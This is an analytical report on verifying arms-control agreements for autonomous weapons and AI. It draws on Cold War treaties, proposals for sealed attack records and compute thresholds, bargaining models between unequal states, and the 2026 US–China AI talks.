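The talks on anti-satellite weapons are the clearest example of a state resisting inspections because of what they might reveal. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections could have settled which spacecraft were weapons, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they might reveal too much about American military and civilian spacecraft. The talks produced no agreement, although the same two governments signed agreements on missiles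 in 1979 and 1987.

This comparison is useful because it holds the governments constant, but it is imperfect. By the mid-1980s Reagan also wanted to build missile defences in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have hindered. There are only five cases, and hardly anyone tried to limit motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe do guard against one bias by leaving out components such as semiconductors. States had little reason to limit these, so including them would have added many more failures to the dead zone.

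### Drones, targeting software and computing clusters

**Small autonomous drones** belong in the dead zone. According to Vaynman and Volpe, a long-range drone was almost certainly military until 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. Companies and armies later came to use similar aircraft for similar tasks. Autonomy makes military and civilian drones even harder to tell apart, because it may consist only of software. Larger weapons are easier to distinguish. Since 1987 a group of states has restricted exports of drones above a certain range and payload, without inspections, but by 2012 its rules covered only 7 percent of the drone models on the market.

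**Targeting software** isn't in the dataset because it supports weapons but isn't one itself. Its trade-off is probably even more severe than that of small drones. Businesses use similar programs to combine data from many sources, so inspectors could learn little about its purpose from the code. To find out how an army uses the software, they would have to see its target lists and the intelligence behind them, which a government would be very reluctant to show a rival. In Iraq, the secrets were close to what the inspectors wanted to see but separate from it.

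**Large computing clusters** are harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe left high-performance computers out of the dataset too, but in an appendix example they rate them as hard to distinguish and widely used. A cluster of thousands of chips is easy to find because it needs a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity. It is harder to learn what the chips are doing, since the same cluster may train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence on the same day.

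A rule on how many chips a state may have at known sites would therefore be much easier to monitor than a rule on what it may do with them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone leave considerable uncertainty about hidden work. An inspector can reduce this uncertainty by rerunning the declared work on separate hardware, but the owner must generally hand over some of that work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds a similar difficulty when inspectors observe tests of AI models. They need enough access to know that they are watching the right model, and that access is a security risk.

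Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states agree to limit actions others can observe, such as attacks, instead of what each state possesses. Such limits need fewer inspections, but states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Their forecast is convincing for software but too pessimistic for AI applications that need large, visible equipment.

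### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

AI could also help with monitoring by searching satellite images for new data centres or comparing factory records with deliveries, and better analysis needs less access. But Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that using AI this way may make agreement harder. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size.

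Even limited reports could reveal a lot. Records of when chips were in use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will be ready. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to consider what future systems could infer from it.

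Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences shares less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises τ for a given amount of access, but it also raises *Wo*. Whether an agreement becomes easier depends on which effect is larger, and Daley has no measurements that would show which is.

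Vaynman made a related argument in 2021, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A state that accepts monitoring wants proof of what the other side is collecting. It can limit what a camera collects by fixing its direction and resolution, but it can't stop a human inspector from looking around. AI makes proof even harder to provide, because the monitoring state would have to reveal its secret algorithms to show what they can extract from the data. Vaynman concluded that AI would probably make agreements less likely, while small satellites would make them more likely because states can use them without anyone's permission.

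Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the monitoring system to separate the answer to the agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give the United States and China all the monitoring data unfiltered, so that each could judge compliance for itself. Unfiltered data would be harder for a cheating state to manipulate but far more useful for spying.

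Daley also proposes testing possible ways to cheat before governments commit to positions. Both sides would agree on the assumptions, and independent teams would repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results are. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades. Daley expects these measures to slow the feedback loop without stopping it. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Filtering also can't limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

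### Whether domestic politics is the larger obstacle

Other scholars instead see domestic politics as the main obstacle. Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984) examines domestic impediments to arms control during the Cold War. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification* argues that winning consent at home can matter as much as the negotiations, and cites SALT II, a missile treaty that the US Senate never approved. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) uses a formal model to show how hawkish leaders may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, because they can bargain harder after an election and voters who look ahead may reward them for waiting.

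Dovish presidents have a different problem, because opponents doubt that they take defence seriously. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* that these presidents can win over legislators by spending more on defence. For example, while seeking votes for New START in 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

Politics also affects how much monitoring a government considers adequate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty that followed did not ban underground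 tests.

Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces American debates over nuclear test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though this would have been difficult to do in secret. Scientists could estimate the chance of detecting such a test, but they couldn't say what chance was high enough.

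The standard can also change with the president. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, signed by George W. Bush, limited nuclear warheads but had no inspections of its own. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, highlighted a report that many Republican senators were judging Barack Obama's New START by a markedly different standard. The two treaties differed in other ways, but monitoring technology does not easily explain the change in standard.

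Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult largely because of the trade-off. Each state refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks, so the hawks can always object that cheating is possible. They also argue that even people who want military superiority should prefer to spend less on it. The trade-off explains why opponents of a treaty can use verification so effectively as an argument against it, but not why the same politicians accept little verification from one president and demand more from another.

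The INF Treaty supports both views. Better inspection methods reduced what each side would reveal, as Coe and Vaynman say. But the Soviet leadership also decided that the secrets in its missile factories mattered less than it had thought, after concluding that its generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

In the model, the two conditions determine whether any level of monitoring could be acceptable to both states. Domestic politics affects how dangerous each government thinks inspections are, and whether it would accept a deal that meets both conditions. Even leaders who wanted an agreement on targeting software would struggle to find a level of monitoring that both states could accept. Such a level may well exist for large computing clusters, so the outcome could depend on how much monitoring is considered politically adequate.

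Neither view fully explains the difficulties in Geneva. The text states adopted in September 2026 includes no international inspections, so fear of inspectors can't be the immediate reason Russia and the United States resisted stronger rules. Both said existing law was enough. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a deal would leave both states better off, and Daley warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If a government expects to gain more from autonomous weapons than from limiting them, it will see *S* as small or absent, and better monitoring alone won't persuade it to sign.

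## How compliance could be checked

Verification can be effective without catching every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms agreements for the United States, considered it effective if it exposed a militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond. Mittelsteadt (2021) adopts this standard for AI in *AI Verification*. He adds that even a weaker system can discourage cheating, because a government that isn't sure it will escape detection may not take the risk.

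### Neutron counts under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, whose range was 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled in a closed canister on its launcher. American negotiators feared that such a canister could hide an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

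The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, which pass through the wall of the missile's canister, so three warheads produce a different reading from one. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure these neutrons from outside. In 1989 the two sides took benchmark readings and settled the procedure. An inspector could then compare any suspicious canister with the benchmarks without opening it.

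Inspectors later used the same detectors under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, Sandia Lab News reports. Under the New START rule, which Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2023) quotes, an object was "in fact, a non-nuclear object" if the average reading was no higher than a number calculated in advance.

The detector was one part of a large inspection system. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) records that American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one factory for as long as 13 years. American planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Even so, according to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate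 Select Committee on Intelligence*, nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden a missile.

Starting in 2014, the State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2017). The treaty ended in 2019. Its inspections had stopped in 2001, so the dispute is weak evidence of how well they worked.

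### Why a trained model gives no such reading

The number of warheads on a missile is a physical fact, and the Soviet Union could not have changed it in the middle of an inspection. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, often billions of them. Inspectors can establish that two files are identical, but they can't tell from the numbers how the model will behave in an untested situation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out how the numbers produce a model's behaviour, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

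Even a perfect method for inspecting a model would not show whether a person chooses the target, because that depends on the ordinary software around the model. The same vision model can draw a box around a truck for a pilot to approve, or steer the drone straight at it.

### Size, weight and other visible features

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that most of these vehicles have no room for a crew, which an inspector can see. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings would show whether an uncrewed aircraft could carry weapons. But about 40 countries already had armed drones, and Altmann did not expect those countries to give them up.

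States could still limit the size, range or payload of drones, although checking these limits would not show whether a person or software chooses the target. Each state would declare its drone types with photographs, weights and dimensions, much as European states did for tanks after the Cold War. Inspectors would compare the declarations with what they found at bases and exercises. They could prove that a drone exceeded the size limit, but range and payload would be harder to verify, because a crew can fit a bigger battery or hang a grenade under a camera drone.

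Inspectors could also look for the hardware that autonomy requires. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, thinks the lack of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, was designed before such chips existed, and Kallenborn himself mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets.

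### Inspecting and testing software

An army is unlikely to let foreigners read all the code in a drone, so Mittelsteadt proposes opening only part of it. The owner would divide the drone's systems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. The parts that release a weapon would be in a verification zone, while the operating system and the navigation software could be in a quarantine zone. Inspectors would trace where a firing command can come from. If it can come from a quarantine zone, they would assume that AI could fire the weapon. If it can come only from the radio receiver, the drone can't fire without an outside command.

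This proof would be useful for a drone that launches missiles, but less useful for a drone that is itself the bomb. Steering that kind of drone into its target is the attack, so its navigation software would have to be open too. A computer on the ground could also send the radio command instead of a person.

Altmann considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously, because the owner could load different code as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt proposes computing a hash of the approved code, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the code. Inspectors who return can compute the hash again to see whether the code is still the same, but they would not know what the drone ran between inspections. Mittelsteadt also suggests attaching a device that monitors the radiation a computer emits as it runs, which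 might reveal unapproved code. That might be practical for a few hundred large aircraft, but hardly for millions of disposable drones.

Inspectors could instead watch the weapon operate on a test range. If it makes no forbidden attack in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of one in any given trial is below about 3/*n*, or about one in a thousand after 3,000 trials. That figure applies only to conditions like those of the test, and the trials would not reveal a hidden mode that needs a code to unlock. Testing is therefore better suited to rules on reliability than to a ban on autonomous attack.

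### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. Their treaty would require a responsible operator and commander for every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with narrow exceptions such as automatic defences against incoming missiles. The army would make and keep its own records of what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of both people.

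A sealed device with publicly known hardware and software, called a "glass box", would compute a hash of each record and store it with the time. A second glass box on the weapon would log the attack and receive the hash from the control station, as evidence that the weapon and the station were in contact. An international treaty organisation would collect the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the records. If a dispute arose, the organisation could ask for the original record, compute its hash again and check that it matches the one collected earlier.

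Altmann thinks the cost of keeping records would be negligible compared with that of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. The records could also help a state refute a false accusation.

In a hypothetical case under the scheme, a single-use drone hits a truck carrying farm workers at 10:14 one morning. The operator had selected the truck on a screen and ordered the attack 14 seconds earlier. Because the drone will not survive, it sends its own data to the control station before impact. The station computes a hash of each record, and the treaty organisation downloads both hashes at its next inspection.

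A month later, a human rights group publishes a video in which drones hit nine trucks on the same road within four seconds. The group alleges that the drones chose the trucks themselves. Altmann writes that very fast reactions, or swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators, could justify an investigation. These signs would not prove the allegation, because drones that follow pre-programmed routes can also arrive together, as Kallenborn notes.

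The organisation waits until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which Altmann expects to take months but not much more than a year. It then asks the army for the records of the attack. It recomputes the hashes, checks that the operator's command came before the strike, and watches the video.

| What the organisation receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| A record that matches its hash and shows an operator selecting the truck | A person chose the target, though the attack may still have been unlawful |
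| A record that matches but shows no selection | The army broke the rule |
| A record that does not match | Someone altered the record or supplied the wrong one |
| No hash for that time and place | The drone was unregistered or belonged to someone else |
| No reply | Nothing, unless the treaty counts a refusal as a breach |

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was genuine, since an army could film an actor at the controls. It also doesn't show that the operator thought about the decision. Altmann acknowledges that the possibilities for cheating still need systematic study.

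Jamming creates another gap. A drone that locks on to a truck for its final approach may lose its radio link 500 metres away, and the explosion then destroys its last data. If the software switches to a different truck, the record will still show a pilot choosing the first one. The scheme would work better for drones on fibre-optic cables, which normally stay connected until impact.

The organisation could also check records at random. If it examines one in a thousand and an army has made 100 forbidden attacks, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. For 3,000 forbidden attacks, the chance is about 95 percent. But a random check can only pick from records the army sealed. To find attacks by unregistered drones, the organisation would have to start from witnesses, videos and wreckage.

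### Chips and large training runs

Governments could check compliance with rules on the most capable AI models by monitoring the computers that train them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The draft agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and intelligence, and track new ones from the few companies that make them. They would also monitor whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

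This suits large models because training them takes many chips. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 10²¹ in a month, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy about a thousand chips for a month. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a thousand expensive chips in one building. If a small vision model for a drone takes 10¹⁹ operations, one chip can train it in about seven hours. Its training run would be a thousandth of the lower threshold, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of university coursework.

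Compute monitoring can provide evidence that nobody is training a new frontier model at a known site, but it can't show that a drone lacks autonomy. It would also do little to stop armies from using existing models in targeting software or to advise commanders. States could cheat by training models on hidden chips. Training methods will also gradually improve, producing more capable models from the same number of operations, so states would have to keep revising the compute thresholds.

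In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic about monitoring chips. He found no known major failure in the strongest versions of verification for nuclear non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, or test bans, although an undetected violation would not appear in that record. Earlier and weaker versions did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb when international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared. Monitoring only declared data centres would repeat that mistake.

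Baker argues that the main difficulties with chips would be no worse than the ones states overcame in nuclear arms control, provided that engineers first develop affordable checks that protect secrets. He also recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they extended inspections to long-range ones.

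### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Insiders can reveal what equipment can't detect, such as a hidden autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national law require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Western governments had believed. But an Iraqi informant known as "Curveball" falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, and the United States cited his claim as a reason to invade in 2003. A whistleblower's account is a good reason to investigate but weak proof by itself. Whistleblowing is also very dangerous in a dictatorship.

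In a challenge inspection, one state demands access to a place or activity it finds suspicious. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, teams of four officers could inspect large military exercises in Europe, and the host had no right to refuse. But a state had to accept only a limited number of inspections, and Harahan records that the parties carried out just five in 1987.

On-site inspections suit large computing clusters, because nobody can move a thousand chips and their cooling equipment overnight. They are much less useful for software, which its owner can delete before the inspectors arrive. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence of compliance at a data centre than at a drone base.

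### How often past agreements had inspectors

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, analyses 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which covers arms control agreements since 1817. The team did the analysis at the centre's two-day research event in April 2026. The paper divides the agreements into four groups: those that an independent body verifies, those where states report on themselves, those that provide only for consultation, and those with no oversight. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The paper counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

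Parts of this classification are doubtful. Tefera and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) among the achievements of independent inspection. But the United States and the Soviet Union checked the SALT agreements of the 1970s with their own satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors visiting missile sites.

The INF Treaty and START had inspectors, but they worked for the other party rather than an independent body. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at the same event, used the same database to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. It found that in bilateral agreements the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases.

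The figure of zero for the 2000s is also questionable. The *Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia*, which five states signed in 2006, requires them to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, including an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The team may have left the treaty out because the IAEA's safeguards system already existed.

These problems don't overturn the main finding. The SALT agreements date from the 1970s, so removing them doesn't affect the count for the 1990s, and adding the Central Asian treaty would raise the next decade's total only from zero to one. A strict definition of "independent" would exclude START, though, which would lower the figure of 17. The count also gives a minor border agreement the same weight as a major nuclear treaty, and it includes only new agreements. Governments have largely stopped creating verified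 agreements, but inspectors still work under older ones, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Whether a ban can work without verification

Some unverified bans are widely respected. Gubrud and Altmann cite those on blinding lasers and "dumdum" bullets, which expand inside the body. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, is a harder test of whether a ban can work without verification, because it covers weapons that could kill on a huge scale. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them but has no inspectors. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the convention's verification about 19 points out of 100, compared with 54 for the INF Treaty.

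The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention failed badly by Nitze's standard, since a militarily significant violation continued for well over a decade without an effective response.

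States later spent six years negotiating a verification protocol. The United States rejected the draft outright in 2001, though Tefera and colleagues say that "major powers" blocked it. American officials said the draft would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Hunger and Zmorzynska (2011) set a more modest aim, to raise confidence in compliance gradually and for more states. They would build on members' yearly exchange of information, the UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use, and the convention's consultation procedure.

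Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention do not appear to have biological weapons, but the ban is only part of the reason. Biological weapons act slowly and their effects are hard to control, which makes them less useful to militaries. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the convention existed. An unverified ban seems to hold best where states have little use for the weapon, or where its use would be so easy to recognise that they fear the response. An outbreak of an unusual disease would at least raise suspicion of a biological attack, just as the same eye injuries across a group of soldiers would raise suspicion that blinding lasers had been used.

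Autonomous weapons that attack vehicles meet neither condition, because armies facing heavy jamming want them and a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a person or software chose it as a target. An unverified ban is more likely to hold for weapons that hunt people in cities, where armies have less to gain and more reason to fear retaliation. Sealed records would be more useful for anti-vehicle drones, because they could reveal violations that would otherwise stay hidden.

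## Bargaining between states with unequal capabilities

Even states that could check each other's compliance would have to agree on who gives up what, and the same limit rarely affects them equally. A ban on drones that hunt for vehicles would weaken a country with a strong air force much less than one that relies on drones because it can't afford aircraft. A cap on the computers that train AI models would mainly restrict the few countries that own them.

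Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes a trade-off he traces to Thomas Schelling. Rivals share an interest in avoiding the costs of an arms race or a war, but each also wants the best terms on the issues that divide them.

| State | What it can gain from a limit | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Keeps its lead at a lower cost | The chance to move further ahead |
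| Close rival | Slows the leader and avoids losing an expensive race | The chance to catch up |
| State without advanced AI | Protection from weapons it can't match | A cheap way to offset a stronger enemy, and possibly access to civilian technology |

A state's place in this table depends on the technology. The United States leads in AI chips, but China can make far more drones, and Ukraine has much more experience using them.

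### Dividing a prize of 1

Suppose two states compete in military AI for a prize worth 1, such as influence over a region. The leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. By racing, the leader can expect 0.70 − 0.15, or 0.55, so it will reject any deal that gives it less. The rival can expect 0.30 − 0.15, or 0.15, so it will accept any deal that leaves the leader with up to 0.85.

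The leader would reject an equal split because 0.50 is less than the 0.55 it expects from a race. Any deal that gives the leader between 0.55 and 0.85 would be better for both states than a race. In practice, the shares might be numbers of weapons or political concessions. The example follows a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995.

Now suppose the rival puts its own chance of winning at 65 percent. It expects 0.50 from a race, so it won't let the leader have more than 0.50. The leader still wants at least 0.55, so no deal remains. The two estimates add up to 135 percent, which means that at least one state is too optimistic. In general, a deal exists only if

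*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of winning that each state gives itself, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs. Here the excess optimism is 0.35 and the combined cost is 0.30.

Agreement is easier when both governments expect a race to do more harm. If they came to believe that each would lose 0.25 by racing, perhaps because of the risk of a serious accident, the leader would need 0.45 and the rival 0.40, so even an equal split would work. Weisiger thinks the great powers show little interest in arms control partly because their leaders don't expect failure to be very damaging. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis to change this during the Cold War. He is less sure that smaller scares have the same effect, so an alarming AI incident might not be enough.

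The leader's interest in settling also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. If it expects its chance of winning to fall from 70 to 50 percent as the rival catches up, a later race would be worth only 0.35 to it, so it has a good reason to settle now. The rival has a reason to wait, because the value of a race to it would rise from 0.15 to 0.35.

A state that considers its lead permanent does not need an agreement to preserve it. A limit can still save it the cost of racing, but that cost may be close to zero if commercial profits pay for the research. In that case, the leader would demand nearly everything at stake, and a rival government would find such a deal hard to defend at home.

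### Why AI makes states disagree about their strength

Governments cannot compare AI capabilities the way a naval attaché could count battleships in a harbour, and the available measures give very different answers. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Yet two weeks later Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones.

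Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They could all be right about the particular thing they are comparing. But each government can choose the comparison that flatters it, and none of these comparisons shows how the two countries' AI weapons would perform against each other in a war.

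A state could correct a rival's mistaken estimate by revealing what it can do, but this may destroy its advantage. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that cyber weapons derive almost all their usefulness from secrecy. By contrast, an enemy could count a state's battleships without making them any less powerful.

Uncertainty doesn't always prevent agreement. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, between unequal enemies as well as evenly matched ones. She argues that political upheaval in a rival country can make agreement more likely. A government that was sure its rival would cheat may begin to think that it might comply, which makes a deal with strict inspections worth the risk. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty, President Reagan's advisers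 were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Uncertainty about a rival's strength is more of an obstacle than uncertainty about its intentions, because it affects what share each state demands.

### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good historical test of the example because its limits were openly unequal. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60, because they believed an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, just below that threshold, and at 60 percent it would be above it, at 1.67 times.

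Japan accepted 60 percent because the United States could outbuild it and the Japanese navy already took up about a third of the national budget. American codebreakers had also read a telegram telling the Japanese delegates they could settle for 60 percent if necessary, so the American negotiators held out for that figure. In the example, a leader who knew the other side's limit would demand 0.85 rather than 0.55. In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

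In 1930 Japan won better terms for some smaller ships, and in 1934 it demanded equality and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936. This fits the example, because Japan had become more confident of its strength while the treaty still reflected the balance of 1922. But Japan's aims had also changed, as its 1931 invasion of Manchuria showed, so a more generous ratio might not have saved the treaty.

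The naval powers also kept other ways to compete. They built large cruisers after 1922 because the treaty didn't limit their number. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers held back from developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. AI that improves many weapons at once may be harder to replace than a battleship was.

### Restraint in exchange for access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of restraint for civilian nuclear technology is also unequal. The treaty exempts the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, which promise only to negotiate towards disarmament, while the others must accept international inspections.

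Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were far from building a bomb, so they gave up little in practice and gained some assurance about their neighbours. Several of those closest to a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. India refused to join because it considered the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, so the exchange of restraint for access to civilian nuclear technology has worked better than the promise of disarmament.

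Emery-Xu and colleagues regard a non-proliferation system with norms on use as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technology. They warn that it may work less well for AI, because software and data are easy to copy. Chips are harder to copy, so states could agree to restraint in return for access to computing power.

The nuclear precedent also shows that a recipient can misuse the technology it is given. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A supplier that handed over advanced chips or model weights would run a similar risk. The risk is smaller if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and lets other countries use it over the internet, because it can monitor use and withdraw access. But those countries then depend on the supplier, which might read their data or cut them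 off in an unrelated dispute.

Offering technology in return for restraint works much better for the most capable models than for small drones. Many states can already build drones from commercial parts and free software, so a supplier has little to offer them.

### What verification scores suggest about equality

Miars and colleagues scored the verification of 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. They combined six variables, giving the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and how deeply inspectors could look, and somewhat less to whether inspections were automatic and how much of a weapon's life they covered.

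| Agreement | Score | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | United States and Soviet Union |
| New START | 56.8 | United States and Russia |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | United States and Soviet Union |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | Iran and six powers |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | More than 30 states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Nearly all states |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | More than 50 states |
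| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | More than 90 states |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Miars and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict verification.

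The symmetry explanation fits the three treaties between Washington and Moscow but not the 2015 Iran deal. Iran was far weaker than the powers it negotiated with, and only Iran had to open its nuclear sites. It agreed because they offered sanctions relief. Symmetry is also hard to separate from the number of parties, since the top three treaties are all bilateral. None of the six variables measures symmetry, so the scores alone can't establish that it was the cause.

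If the explanation is right, the United States and China are more likely to accept strict verification in a bilateral agreement than in a treaty open to every state. The Iran deal suggests that a weaker state may also accept inspections if it gets enough in return.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their leaders issued a statement on nuclear decisions in Lima that November. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026.

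At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own list of results, and the two texts on these measures are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing wrote "AI". The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

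Neither text limits a weapon. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

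The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

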